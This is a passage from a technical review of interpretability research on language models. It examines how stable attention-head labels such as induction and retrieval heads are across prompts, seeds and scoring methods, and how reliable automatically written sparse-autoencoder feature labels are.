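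Another of their tests is weaker than it looks. They took the activation at the last position from one run, inserted it into another, and checked whether the model now gave the first run's answer. In the four larger models it did so at least 94% of the time, whether or not the two runs used the same band. However, in the 160M and 410M models they made the swap after the final layer, where the inserted activation completely determines the next word, so the model had to give the first run's answer whatever mechanism had produced it. In the 1B and 1.4B models, only two layers remained after the swap.

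All these tests found little difference, so Bayat Makou and colleagues checked whether the method could detect one. They trained ten tiny transformers on a task with two rules. One cue at the start of the prompt meant "copy the word that followed this one earlier", and another meant "ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table". Seven models learned both rules. In six of those seven, ablating the attention heads in the upper layers damaged only copying, and ablating the MLP blocks there damaged only the memorised answers, so the two rules used different parts of the model.

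In those six models, circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.79 and circuits for different rules by 0.21; circuit size alone would give 0.14. When a circuit for one rule was tested on the other, it chose the right answer over its own rule's answer 58% of the time, close to guessing. So the method can detect separate mechanisms when one relies on attention and the other on MLP blocks. It might miss a subtler difference, such as a model using the same connections for rare and common words but at different positions in the text, because ACDC makes one decision per connection for all positions.

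### How many heads kept their labels

The same study labelled all 1,088 heads in the five models by where each attends from the last position. A head could count as "previous token" if it put at least 0.20 of its attention on the preceding token, "sink" if it put at least 0.30 on the first token, or "induction" if it put at least 0.15 on the earlier copy of the current word. The study also divided each of these scores by its cutoff and required the highest result to be at least 1.5 times the second highest. Heads that spread their attention widely and had no clear top score were labelled "diffuse".

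These labels agreed across draws for 77–87% of heads. The network, the task and the layout of the prompt all stayed the same, so using new words of the same kind was enough to change the labels of the remaining 13–23%.

Bayat Makou and colleagues don't report how much agreement to expect by chance, but it can be estimated from the share of heads with each label. In the 1.4B model, 67% of heads are sinks, 27% diffuse, 4% previous-token and 2% induction. Two random assignments in these proportions would agree on 0.67² + 0.27² + 0.04² + 0.02², or about 52% of heads. In the 70M model, where the shares are more even, they would agree on 31%. (If the published figure requires all three draws to agree, chance agreement would be lower, at 32% for the 1.4B model and 10% for the 70M model.) The labels clearly agree more often than chance, but most of the agreement is on sinks and diffuse heads. The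 reported shares imply only 27 induction heads, so overall agreement would fall by less than 3 points even if all of them changed label.

The cutoffs matter about as much as the words do. Halving or doubling them changed between 7% and 35% of labels.

A more basic problem is that the "induction" label goes to heads that attend to the earlier copy of the current word. An induction head attends to the word after that copy, which is what the prefix-matching score measures. When the researchers measured attention at that position instead, 13% of all heads changed label. There, 100 heads passed the 0.15 cutoff, almost four times the number labelled "induction". Part of that increase may come from a looser rule, since the count of 100 seems to require only the cutoff and not the margin over the runner-up.

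The label does identify something stable when heads are measured at the right position. In the 1.4B model, all 25 heads that passed belong to the circuit's core, the part that appeared in every condition. In every model above 70M, heads that passed were more common in the core than elsewhere. The copying heads seem to stay much the same across word frequencies, while the connections around them vary.

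### The same head on altered sentences

Trying new words in a fixed template is a mild test of a label. Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, changed the sentences themselves. They studied how Pythia models interpret ambiguous nouns, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". In the 14M model, head 2 of layer 3 directed 0.76 of the noun's attention to the adjective, and this attention grew during training as the model got better at telling the meanings apart. "Disambiguation head" would be a natural label for it.

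But the adjective always came immediately before the noun. When Rivière and Trott inserted a phrase, as in "friendly sort of lamb", the head attended mainly to "of". The head is therefore closer to a previous-token head, although it attends more to these adjectives than to preceding words in general. Head 1 in the same layer kept attending to the adjective. When a verb determined the noun's meaning instead, as in "swung the bat", an almost entirely different set of heads responded, mostly in layer 6.

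In the 410M model, several heads attended to the informative word in all of these variants, so the label fits them better. They also seem to matter less. Rivière and Trott measured how much of the variation in human judgements of meaning each model could explain. In the 14M model, ablating the candidate heads lowered this score more than ablating other heads in the layer, by about a fifth of the intact model's score. In the 410M model, ablating the most consistent heads lowered it by only 0.001 more than ablating the comparison heads, on a scale from 0 to 1. Other heads may do the same job, as the backup heads do in the name-completion task.

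### Finding the same head after retraining

Head 2 in one copy of a transformer need not correspond to head 2 in a retrained copy, because swapping two heads within a layer, along with their weights, leaves the model's output unchanged. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, distinguishes several properties that might carry over between copies. Each copy might contain a head with the same function, and those heads might also form at the same point in training, sit in similar layers or connect to similar components.

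Trott tested this on previous-token heads in nine seeds of each of four Pythia models, from 14M to 410M parameters. Each head's score was its average attention from each token to the one before it in ten short stories. In every model size, the strongest head began to specialise after roughly 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps. A single curve fitted to all the seeds and sizes explained 95% of the variation in the strongest head's score over training. The strongest head's layer varied considerably more than its timing. Rivière and Trott found the same pattern in nine seeds of the 14M model. Attention to the informative adjective always rose most between steps 1,000 and 2,000, but the strongest head was in layer 3 in about half the seeds and in layer 4 in the rest.

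So the claim "this design develops a previous-token head early in training" survives retraining, but "layer 3, head 2" identifies that head in only one copy. Both studies follow the best head in each network, though, and every network has one. They don't measure how many heads would pass a fixed cutoff in each seed. That number can be much less stable, as the count of grid units was in Wang and colleagues' navigation networks.

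### Matching every head

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, compared whole networks instead of looking for one kind of head. They trained 26 designs of small GPT-style models, with 50 seeds for each design of two, four or eight layers and 5 seeds for each of the two 12-layer designs. They ran 100 prompts through each network and wrote down each head's attention weights as a table, with one row per token. The stability of head i in network m is

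S = 1/(N − 1) · Σₙ maxⱼ [ average over prompts of cos(Aᵢ, Bⱼ) ],

where N is the number of networks, the sum runs over the other networks n, Aᵢ is the head's attention table and Bⱼ is the table of head j in the same layer of network n. The cosine is 1 if the tables are proportional and 0 if they have no non-zero entries in common. In words, the researchers find the most similar head in each other network and average those best similarities.

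In an eight-layer model with eight heads per layer, average stability was about 1.0 in the first layer, fell to about 0.70 in layer 5 and rose again towards the last layer. This dip was larger in deeper models. Stability also fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 words. Training with AdamW, a version of the usual optimiser that steadily shrinks the weights (weight decay), raised stability in the deeper models and in those with only attention layers, while leaving the quality of their predictions almost unchanged.

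In later layers, the less stable heads tended to be more important when the researchers ablated them. This would make labels less reliable for the more important heads, but the researchers describe the correlations as small and noisy, and in this model each correlation is based on only eight heads.

### What would unrelated heads score?

A stability of 0.70 is hard to interpret without knowing how unrelated heads would score. The February 2026 preprint reports no such baseline, whether from untrained networks, shuffled attention or randomly paired heads. There are several reasons to expect the baseline to be high.

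Taking the best match raises the similarity score even when the heads are unrelated. Suppose the similarity between unrelated heads follows a bell curve with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The best of 8 candidates would then average 0.64, and the best of 16 would average 0.68. Bali and colleagues acknowledge this effect when they allow matches from any layer, which raises the scores slightly. Several heads can also match the same partner, so a high average doesn't mean each head has its own counterpart.

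Attention to the first token could matter more. Many heads in language models direct much of their attention there when they have nothing else to do, and sinks were the largest or joint largest group in all five Pythia models. If two heads each give a share w of their attention to the first token and the rest to different tokens, their cosine on a long prompt is about

w² / (w² + (1 − w)²).

At w = 0.6 this is 0.69, almost the same as the average in layer 5, and at w = 0.8 it is 0.94. The heads in these small models may well attend less to the first token, but the preprint's numbers can't rule out attention this high.

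Scores fall on longer prompts partly because of how the measure works. The first token can attend only to itself, and the second only to itself and the first, so all heads partly agree on short prompts. In the same example, two heads with w = 0.6 would score 0.84 on a prompt of 5 tokens and 0.71 on one of 50.

The gain from weight decay may have a similar explanation. Smaller query and key weights make attention flatter, and two flat patterns resemble each other whatever the heads do. In 25 of the 26 designs, layers with larger query weights had lower stability, which would fit either more reproducible heads or flatter ones. (The eight two-layer designs add little to that count, since a correlation across two layers can only be +1 or −1.)

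The preprint's closest thing to a baseline measures how similar the heads within one layer of a network are to each other. This similarity follows the same pattern across layers as stability, with the most distinctive heads in the middle layers. If all the heads in a layer look alike, any of them will have a good match in another network. A more informative test would compare a head's best match in another seed with its best match among the other heads in its own layer, since only a closer match in the other seed would show that this particular head had reappeared.

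Bali and colleagues also report that the residual stream, the running total to which every component adds its output, is more stable than the heads. They used different similarity scores for the residual stream and the heads, so the numbers aren't on the same scale.

### From matching heads to matching labels

The study assigns no labels, and its similarity scores can be high when a label would not carry over or low when it would. Suppose a head gives 0.84 of its attention to the first token and 0.16 to the word an induction head should copy, while its match in another seed gives 0.87 and 0.13. The cosine similarity between the two attention patterns is above 0.999, but only the first head would be labeled an induction head if the label required at least 0.15 of attention on the word to be copied.

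Conversely, two induction heads could have low similarity on ordinary prompts, which contain little repetition to copy, and still behave identically on repeated text. Like the prefix-matching score, the comparison also doesn't measure what the heads write. To learn whether a label survives retraining, researchers would have to repeat the labelling on the model from every seed, record how many heads pass and in which layers, and ablate those heads to see what changes.

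For single neurons, the best evidence is still Dravid and colleagues' search for "Rosetta Neurons", which included untrained networks as a baseline. Their results suggest that the neurons that are easiest to name tend to reappear after retraining, but that a neuron picked at random from a large model probably has no counterpart that its label could apply to.

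## Retrieval heads: fixed lists and moment-to-moment behaviour

A head's behaviour can change from one token to the next within a single answer, and a label based on an average over many answers hides this. "Retrieval heads", which copy information from a long text into the model's answer, are a good test case. One group of researchers describes them as a small, fixed set, but another reports that the set keeps changing.

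### Finding a planted sentence

To find these heads, researchers plant a sentence (the "needle") in a long, unrelated text (the "haystack") and ask a question that only the needle answers. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, used needles such as a sentence recommending a sandwich in a particular San Francisco park. They counted a needle token as copied by a head if, when the model wrote that token, the head gave its highest attention weight to the same token in the needle. The retrieval score is

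|g|/|k|,

where |k| is the number of tokens in the needle and |g| is the number that the head copied. A head that copies four tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.4. Wu and colleagues averaged this score over about 600 tests per model, with texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens and the needle at ten different depths. They labelled a head a retrieval head if its average was above 0.1.

Between 3% and 6% of heads passed the cutoff of 0.1, while 45–73% scored exactly zero. The number that pass depends heavily on the cutoff. Wu and colleagues report in the published version that only 0.1–0.8% of heads scored above 0.5. In a model with 1,024 heads, raising the cutoff from 0.1 to 0.5 would reduce the number of retrieval heads from 31–61 to 1–8. *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) uses the same kind of score with a cutoff of 0.01, which would also admit some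 of the 25–52% of heads that Wu and colleagues found between 0 and 0.1.

They also found that later training hardly changes the set. The heads' scores in a base model correlated at 0.84 to 0.91 with those in its fine-tuned or extended version. Correlations between model families were close to zero, but this means little because heads within a layer are numbered arbitrarily.

To check that the heads matter, Wu and colleagues ablated them and tested the models on needles they had not used for detection. A version of Llama-2-7B scored 63.6 without its top 20 retrieval heads and 94.7 without 20 random heads. Ablating 50 retrieval heads brought every model they tested below 50.

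Some heads on the fixed list are active only some of the time. A head can average a score of 0.1 by copying a tenth of the needle in every test or the whole needle in a tenth of the tests, so Wu and colleagues also recorded how often each head copied at least one token. Only 12 heads in the Llama model and 36 in a Yi model did so in every test. The weaker heads responded to certain phrases or contexts. When the researchers ablated only the strongest heads, the model often recalled just part of the needle.

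### Other scores select other heads

*Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) points out that a retrieval score based on copying can miss heads that help a model paraphrase a passage or reason about it. *Contrastive Retrieval Heads for Improved Attention-Based Reranking* (2025) selected heads for ranking documents by relevance. In Llama-3.1-8B, none of the top eight contrastive heads were among the top eight from the needle test, and only three were among the top eight query-focused heads.

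Even two scores based on the needle test can produce different lists of retrieval heads. Bayram (2026), in *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, compared a quick score, taken once at the start of the answer, with a stricter one that follows the head through the answer's tokens. The Jaccard overlap between the two lists (heads on both lists divided by heads on either) was 0.22 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.47 in OLMo-2-7B. If the lists are equally long, they share about 36% and 64% of their heads, respectively.

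Both lists may still contain heads that matter. Ablating the 87 heads on the quick list for OLMo-2 lowered accuracy on the needle test from 100% to zero, while ablating 87 random heads had no effect. In Qwen2.5, ablating 58 heads from its quick list lowered accuracy to 58%, and ablating random heads again had no effect. So the quick score identifies heads that matter for the test, but a particular head's label can depend on which score the researcher uses.

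The label "retrieval" may also overstate what some of these heads can do. In *HeadMem* (2026), the detected heads in Llama and Mistral models matched words in the question to the same words in the text and attended to whatever came next, much as induction heads do. They missed evidence that shared no words with the question.

### Scoring each token separately

Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, kept the copying rule but didn't average the scores. At each token of the answer, a head scores 1 if it copies that token from the needle and 0 if it doesn't. Their needles contained a random string of letters and digits, so the model couldn't have learned the answer in training.

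In Llama-3.1-8B, an average of about 13 of the 1,024 heads were active at each step (standard deviation 7.7), but 238 were active at some point. The heads active at one step had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.28 with those active at the next. Their overlap with the 20 heads that scored highest on average was 0.35.

To check whether 20 heads were too few, Lin and colleagues compared the active heads with longer fixed lists. The overlap fell to 0.21 for the top 50 heads and 0.12 for the top 100. They concluded that even the longer lists miss most of the active heads.

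The Jaccard measure doesn't support that conclusion, because it also falls when a list grows longer than the set it is compared with. If 13 heads are active and all of them are in the top 20, the overlap is 13/20 = 0.65. If all 13 are in the top 100, it is only 13/100 = 0.13. An observed value of 0.12 is therefore close to the maximum for a list of 100.

The same reasoning gives a minimum for how many active heads are on the top-100 list. The two sets together contain at least 100 heads, so if s active heads are on the list, the overlap is at most s/100. The average of s is therefore at least 100 times the average overlap. For Llama-3.1-8B, this means that on average at least 12.36 of the 12.97 active heads, or 95%, are on the list.

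| Model | Active heads per step | Overlap with top 20 | Overlap with top 100 | Highest possible overlap with top 100 | Share of active heads in top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.97 | 0.351 | 0.124 | 0.130 | at least 95% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9.69 | 0.313 | 0.096 | 0.097 | at least 99% |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.18 | 0.461 | 0.180 | 0.202 | at least 89% |
| Llama-2-13B | 6.20 | 0.208 | 0.061 | 0.062 | at least 98% |
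| Phi-4-mini | 6.13 | 0.185 | 0.061 | 0.061 | at least 98% |

The last two columns are this report's calculations from the paper's published averages. They assume that the head counts and the overlaps cover the same steps. The fixed ranking is very informative. Its top 50 heads include at least 74% of the active heads in every model, while even a random list of 100 heads would include only about 10% of those in Llama-3.1-8B.

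The top 20 heads do worse, containing an estimated two thirds or so of the active heads in Llama-3.1-8B, based on the averages. In Qwen3-8B, about 20 heads are active at a typical step, so a list of 20 can cover them only if almost every head on it is active. The results therefore suggest that the ranking is sound but a cutoff of 20 is too strict.

The longer list of the top 100 heads includes nearly all those that copy a given token, but only about 12 of the 100 are copying at any one step in Llama-3.1-8B. Being on this list means that a head sometimes retrieves, but it is weak evidence that the head is retrieving at a given step.

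Of the 238 heads that were active at some point, at least 138 are outside the top 100, and those outside it together account for less than 5% of the activity. Some of that activity may be coincidence, since a random string can contain the same character several times, and a head that attends to the wrong copy still scores 1.

Lin and colleagues also used entropy to measure how widely the activity is spread across heads. Their value for Llama-3.1-8B is 3.82 (using natural logarithms), equivalent to 45 equally active heads. The values for three other models correspond to between 20 and 61 heads, which is consistent with a pool of between 20 and 100. The value for Llama-2-13B corresponds to 134 heads, which is impossible if at least 98% of the activity is in the top 100, so one of the published figures for this model may be wrong.

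The fixed ranking probably comes from needle tests much like the ones used to find the active heads, so the calculation doesn't show that the ranking would hold for other tasks.

### Choosing and testing heads on the same token

Lin and colleagues also argue that the heads on the fixed list can't replace the ones active at a given moment. For every token, they ran the model normally, noted which heads copied the token, discarded it, and ran the same step again with those heads ablated. For comparison, they ablated the same average number of heads, chosen either from the top of the fixed list or at random. In Llama-3.1-8B, ablating the active heads almost completely destroyed the model's ability to find the needle, while the other two ablations did much less damage.

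This comparison is biased against the fixed list. The first run identifies the heads attending to the right token at that exact step, and the second run removes those heads. A fixed list has to be chosen without this information. With about 13 heads ablated, some heads on the fixed list will be idle at any given step, while other heads that are copying the token remain in place. The experiment is good evidence that the model needs the heads that are copying, but it doesn't show that a long enough fixed list would miss them.

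A second experiment ablated a growing number of the active heads. Other heads then started to copy the needle, much as backup components do, and at the peak of an answer, between 4.5 and 7 of these replacements were in the fixed top 20. Accuracy still fell from 100% to zero by the time 20 heads were ablated. But only about 13 heads are active at a typical step, so ablating up to 20 removes all of them at most steps. The collapse is therefore little evidence about whether the fixed heads are good substitutes.

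Other studies choose heads on one set of examples and test them on another. *A Broader Look into MLLM's Retrieval Heads* (2026), which studies models that handle images as well as text, ablates the chosen heads only on held-out examples. It subtracts the score after this ablation from the average score after ablating the same number of random heads in each layer.

*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) addresses a similar objection to its own method. The method selects heads whose output pushes the model towards the right answer, so removing them should hurt performance even if they retrieve nothing. As a control, the researchers ablated heads whose contribution to the answer came mainly from outside the needle. This did about as little damage as ablating random heads, so where a head reads from seems to matter.

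A fair test of the changing set would use earlier tokens to predict which heads will be active, then ablate those heads. Lin and colleagues trained a small network to identify the active heads from the model's internal state. It did well, with F1 scores from 0.80 to 0.86, but it reads the final layer's state at the same step, after the heads have acted. The researchers also found strong correlations between this state and the heads active one or two tokens later, which they interpret as planning. But neighbouring steps resemble each other, so some correlation would appear even without planning.

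### Five heads, ten heads, twenty heads

Lin and colleagues then compared the two kinds of list on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one passage. They hid the passages from the model and used a few heads to decide which parts to reveal. The heads were either predicted afresh at each retrieval, taken from a fixed list, or random. These are the shares of questions that Llama-3.1-8B answered exactly right:

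| Number of heads | Predicted at each retrieval | Fixed list | Random, redrawn each time | Random, fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45.6% | 39.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% |
| 10 | 28.6% | 28.0% | 28.0% | 27.6% |
| 20 | 29.2% | 28.2% | 27.4% | 27.6% |

Both the predicted and the fixed lists are far better than random ones with five heads, but the advantage nearly vanishes with ten. All the scores are multiples of 0.2%, which suggests a sample of 500 questions. If so, the predicted heads' lead over the fixed ones at ten heads is about three questions. Without any passages, the model scored 25.2%.

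Lin and colleagues describe the predicted heads as consistently better, and say the drop occurs because a longer list includes idle heads. But by their own count, about 13 heads are active at a typical step in this model, so a list of ten shouldn't need any idle ones. Their explanation could still be right, since that count comes from the needle test and the question-answering test uses a different score. However, the collapse at ten heads suggests that the results depend at least as much on how the method combines the heads' attention as on which heads it uses.

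Results in the other models were mixed. With five heads, the predicted list was ahead by 1.6 points in Phi-4-mini, 0.8 in Qwen3-8B and 0.6 in Llama-2-13B, but the fixed list was ahead by 4.4 points in Llama-3.2-3B.

### When the active heads change

The active heads may change more at some moments than at others. Go and Park (2026), in *PeekKV*, measured a head's activity by the highest attention weight it gave to any one prompt token, leaving out the first tokens and the most recent ones. They ranked the heads by total activity over a whole answer and checked how well activity at a single token predicted this ranking. The rank correlation was 0.58 for the last token of the prompt and 0.77 for the first token of the answer.

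On a set of programming tasks, the correlation at the first token of the answer was only 0.41. These answers begin with about five formatting tokens on average, such as the marks that open a code block. At the first token with real content, the correlation was back up to 0.77. Go and Park conclude that the set of active heads changes when the model stops reading and starts to answer, and again on formatting tokens, but stays much the same from one content token to the next.

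Formatting can't explain most of the changes that Lin and colleagues saw, because the answers in their experiments consisted largely of random strings. The difference probably comes from the scores, since an all-or-nothing score can make a head seem to switch on and off when its attention has moved only slightly. Suppose a head gives 0.40 of its attention to the right token and 0.38 to its neighbour in the needle. If the two weights swap at the next step, the head's score falls from 1 to 0, although it is still reading the needle. Under Go and Park's measure, its activity would hardly change.

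A model normally stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens. To save memory, Go and Park discarded many of them for heads that don't need distant text. With a tenth of the usual memory, Llama-3.1-8B scored 89.9 on a collection of long-text tasks when they chose the heads afresh for each input, and 80.6 when they used a fixed list. With full memory, it scored 93.9.

Part of this gain may come from a better choice of which tokens to keep, since the two methods also differed in that. The fixed list remained competitive elsewhere and scored slightly higher on one set of tool-use tasks (43 to 40). It also predicted the active heads better on ten of twelve kinds of task than an existing method that selects them from the model's attention to the prompt.

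### The same head can read two tokens or thousands

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Full Attention Strikes Back* that the ranking of heads is stable but the amount each head reads varies. They placed the same passage at the beginning and end of a long document and scored each head by how much attention the second copy gave to the first. The scores hardly changed between documents, so they used a single document to choose the heads for each model.

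They chose the cutoff by testing how it affected performance, which is more informative than picking a round number. In a model with 1,536 heads, they let about 15% attend to the whole text and limited the rest mainly to nearby tokens. When they reduced the share to 10%, the score on a set of mathematics questions fell from 88.2 to 79.3. Raising it from 15% to 30% brought no improvement. A list can therefore leave out heads that matter for performance even if every head on it is labelled correctly.

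How many tokens these heads attend to depends on the query. In a needle test, two tokens received 96.6% of a retrieval head's attention. When the current token was "Galápagos" in a long passage, the head spread 90% of its attention over about 8,000 tokens, because it attended to many related words. Across the retrieval heads in one layer, 90% of the attention covered an average of about 470 tokens when the task was to find a single needle, and 2,460 in a harder version with several similar needles and texts of the same length.

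How widely a retrieval head spreads its attention also depends partly on the head itself. In a text of about 64,000 tokens, 90% of one head's attention fell on 21 tokens, while 90% of another's was spread over 24,621. The first head's attention was also concentrated on far fewer tokens than the second's in texts half and twice as long.

A fixed limit on how many tokens each head attends to can therefore greatly reduce performance. When Zhou and colleagues restricted every retrieval head to its 4,096 most relevant tokens, the model averaged 70.5 on long-text tasks. It averaged 85.5 with a limit that adapted to the query and 86.2 with no limit.

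This variation also affects which heads get the label. A head that spreads its attention over 8,000 related words would seldom score under the copying rule, even if the model relied on the information the head gathered.

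## Written labels for sparse-autoencoder features

Each feature of a sparse autoencoder gets its own label, usually a phrase such as "mentions of coffee and related terms", whereas many attention heads can share the label "retrieval head". The autoencoder for a single layer often has between 16,000 and 262,000 features, too many for people to describe by hand. Researchers therefore have a language model write the labels, and usually have one check them too.

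### How a feature gets its label

In symbols, an autoencoder computes feature strengths z from an activation vector x, and an approximation x̂ from z:

z = ReLU(W_enc·x + b_enc) and x̂ = W_dec·z + b_dec.

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training brings x̂ close to x while keeping most entries of z at zero. Each feature has an encoder direction, which determines when it is active, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the reconstruction. A label normally describes only when the feature is active, not how it affects the model's output.

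The method began with neurons, when Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 label all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL (*Language models can explain neurons in language models*, 2023). OpenAI acknowledged that people still wrote better labels. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) then tested the 0.6% of labels that GPT-4 had rated highest. Neurons activated in 64% of the cases where these labels predicted they would, and the labels predicted only half of the actual activations.

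Researchers now mostly label features, and the cost has fallen sharply. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) built an open-source pipeline with several cheaper ways to score labels. EleutherAI, the research group behind it, estimated that labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

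In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a typical method to label features and test the labels. For each feature, they gave GPT-4o-mini up to 15 of the texts that activated it most and asked for a short description. They then gave a second copy of GPT-4o-mini the description and 100 texts, and asked it to predict which ones activated the feature. Fifty did, at various strengths, and 50 did not. The detection score is the share it got right, and guessing would give 0.5. The related fuzzing score tests the description on single tokens. The model has to distinguish texts with the activating tokens marked from texts with random tokens marked.

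### What strong activations leave out

The 15 texts that activate a feature most strongly can be a poor sample of everything that activates it. Suppose a feature is active in 10,000 passages. All the passages in the strongest quarter mention coffee, but only 80%, 50% and 30% of those in the next three quarters do. A model that saw only the top 15 would label the feature "coffee", and the label's precision would seem to be 100% when it is 65% across all 10,000 passages. Top-60 precision has the same weakness in image classifiers. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) therefore gave one of their labelling models five texts from each quarter of the feature's range of strengths.

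Even when the test includes weak activations, a faulty label can score well. If a feature responds to coffee in 90% of its active passages and to coffins in the other 10%, the label "coffee" gets about 5 of the 100 test passages wrong and scores 0.95. A label that is too broad is even harder to catch. Suppose a feature responds to "coffee" only after "cup of". The label "coffee" is then wrong about all other mentions of coffee, but the test can reveal this only if its inactive passages include such a mention. If one passage in 1,000 mentions coffee, 50 random inactive passages have only about a 5% chance of including one.

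Testing a label on equal numbers of active and inactive texts also makes it look more reliable than it is, because most features are rarely active. A label that fits 90% of active passages and 10% of inactive ones scores 0.90 on such a test. But if the feature is active in 1% of ordinary passages, only about 8% of the passages that fit the label will activate it.

A better test would include near misses, such as sarcasm and fiction for a "deception" feature. *Case Study*, a critique of how researchers validate features, points out that they rarely run such tests. It also argues that the texts that activate a feature most strongly can't confirm a label that a model wrote from those same texts.

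### Coffee and coffins

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tested near misses by hand in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*. They used public autoencoders for all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B, with about 32,000 features per layer and labels written by o4-mini.

Some labels described their features well. The layer-18 feature "mentions of coffee and related terms" responded to coffee words in English, German and Japanese, and its activation rose steadily across four sets of sentences that were increasingly relevant to coffee. But a layer-29 feature labeled "references to coffee" responded to the token "coff", including in "coffin". A "Morocco" feature responded to "mor" in words such as "morsel" and "morals". Another feature, labeled as being about exposure to hazards or influential experiences, was just as active on text about a photographer's exposure settings.

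Labels also failed to distinguish similar features. Layer 18 has five features with coffee in their labels. For each one, Ronge and colleagues chose ten terms that fitted its label especially well, such as "WiFi" for the feature about café culture, and measured how all five responded. The feature with the matching label responded most strongly in only two of the five sets. The feature for "drinks, particularly wine and coffee" responded to "cup of poison" but not to the word "coffee" alone.

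The most extreme mismatch was a feature labeled "references to discussions or mentions of climate change and its impacts", which was active on 96.67% of tokens. Even if one token in 100 came from a discussion of climate change, at most about 1% of the feature's activations would fit the label. The label might still describe the feature's strongest activations, which would make the mismatch an example of the sampling problem.

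Ronge and colleagues chose their examples by hand, so the study doesn't show how common such errors are. But three features in different layers shared the label "references to coffee" and responded differently to the same text, so a label's wording can't guarantee how a feature behaves.

### One word with two meanings

The coffin example suggests that some components respond to spelling rather than meaning. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (Ait Hou and Hwa, 2026) tested this with 407 ambiguous words. It compared a model's neuron activations for one word used in two senses (a river "bank" and a "bank" that lends money) and for two different words with the same meaning. In all nine models, which had 110 million to 70 billion parameters, activations were more similar when the word was the same than when the meaning was the same. In the largest model, the average cosine similarity was 0.117 for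 the same word and 0.076 for the same meaning.

They then looked for GPT-2 neurons that responded consistently to a particular word, and more strongly to it than to other words. Of these "form detectors", 67.3% hardly distinguished between the word's two meanings, and only 0.1% distinguished them sharply. The way the neurons were selected partly explains the 67.3%. A neuron that responded to only one meaning of "bank" would respond inconsistently across sentences with that word, so it would be less likely to count as a form detector.

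GPT-2 also processes text from left to right, and Ait Hou and Hwa measured activations at the ambiguous word itself. In a sentence that begins "The bank was", only "The" comes before "bank", so no neuron could respond to the intended meaning at that word. Some of the failure to distinguish meanings is therefore unavoidable at that position.

Even with sparse autoencoders, 18–32% of the GPT-2 features active on these words with two meanings responded about equally to both, depending on the layer. An autoencoder with four times as many features gave nearly the same result. If the examples that activated such a feature most strongly came from financial news, a model might label it "financial institutions" when the correct label would be "the word 'bank'".

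Ait Hou and Hwa's main example of a misleading label is less convincing as an example of a feature that follows word form. The feature is labelled "intensifying adjectives and adverbs describing sound or scale", but it is active on 47.5% of inputs and doesn't distinguish the meanings of 232 different words, including "foot", "church" and "cell". The label is clearly wrong, but a feature that responds to so many unrelated words isn't following the form of any one of them.

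### Every word in "sta" except "state"

A label can fit a feature's activations and still hide an arbitrary exception, often because of the dictionary's size. In a larger dictionary, a broad feature may split into several narrower ones, which is called feature splitting. Ronge and colleagues describe how one "San Francisco" feature became two in an autoencoder four times as large, and eleven in one 34 times as large. Splitting does no harm if the narrower features correspond to sensible subtopics.

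Because of feature absorption, a feature's label can have exceptions that readers would be unlikely to guess. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, give the example of a feature for words that start with L, which may stay inactive on "lion" because a more specific "lion" feature is active instead.

Kim and colleagues found a similar pair among the 16,384 features for one layer of Gemma-2-9b. One feature responded to words that begin with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", but apparently not to "state", which activated a second feature. The labels seemed accurate when an expert read them one at a time. The expert noticed the gap only when *DECODE*, a visual tool for comparing features, displayed both features' activating texts side by side. Scoring one feature at a time would not reveal this problem, and someone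 who relied on the first feature to find words that begin with "sta" would miss every instance of "state".

Three experts used the tool for about two hours each. They judged between 138 and 168 items by hand, and classifiers trained on those judgements sorted the remaining features. In the final totals, only 18 to 57 of the 16,384 features had arbitrary splits. Between 45% and 51% counted as well explained, and most of the rest seemed to respond to texts with no common pattern.

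These totals are rough because the classifiers often disagreed with a reference set of 233 features that one of the researchers had labelled with help from a language model. On the same set, a rule based only on automatic scores classified 58% of the patternless features as well explained. It correctly identified only 10% of them, while the experts identified 67–87%. The comparison depends on one researcher's judgement, but it suggests that many meaningless labels get high scores.

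### Do labels score better than chance?

A capable language model might find a plausible description for almost any set of texts. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained autoencoders on language models with random weights. In many settings, labels for the resulting features scored about as well as labels for features from trained models.

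Korznikov and colleagues instead used a trained language model, Gemma-2-2B, and randomised parts of the autoencoder. In one baseline, each decoder direction started at random and had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. The labels for this "soft-frozen" version had an average detection score of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary autoencoder of the same type.

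The small gap shows that a high score doesn't require the decoder to move far from its random start, but the constraint leaves plenty of room for learning, so this baseline is much less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to the start. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma-2-2B, whose activations have 2,304 dimensions, typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in magnitude. The encoder, which determines when each feature is active, was also free to train.

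A stricter test of the labels freezes the encoder at random values, so training can change only a feature's threshold and what it adds to the reconstruction. About 30% of features trained this way still scored above 0.7. Ordinary features clearly do better, averaging 0.90, but a score of 0.7 for a single feature is weak evidence that the autoencoder learned anything about that feature.

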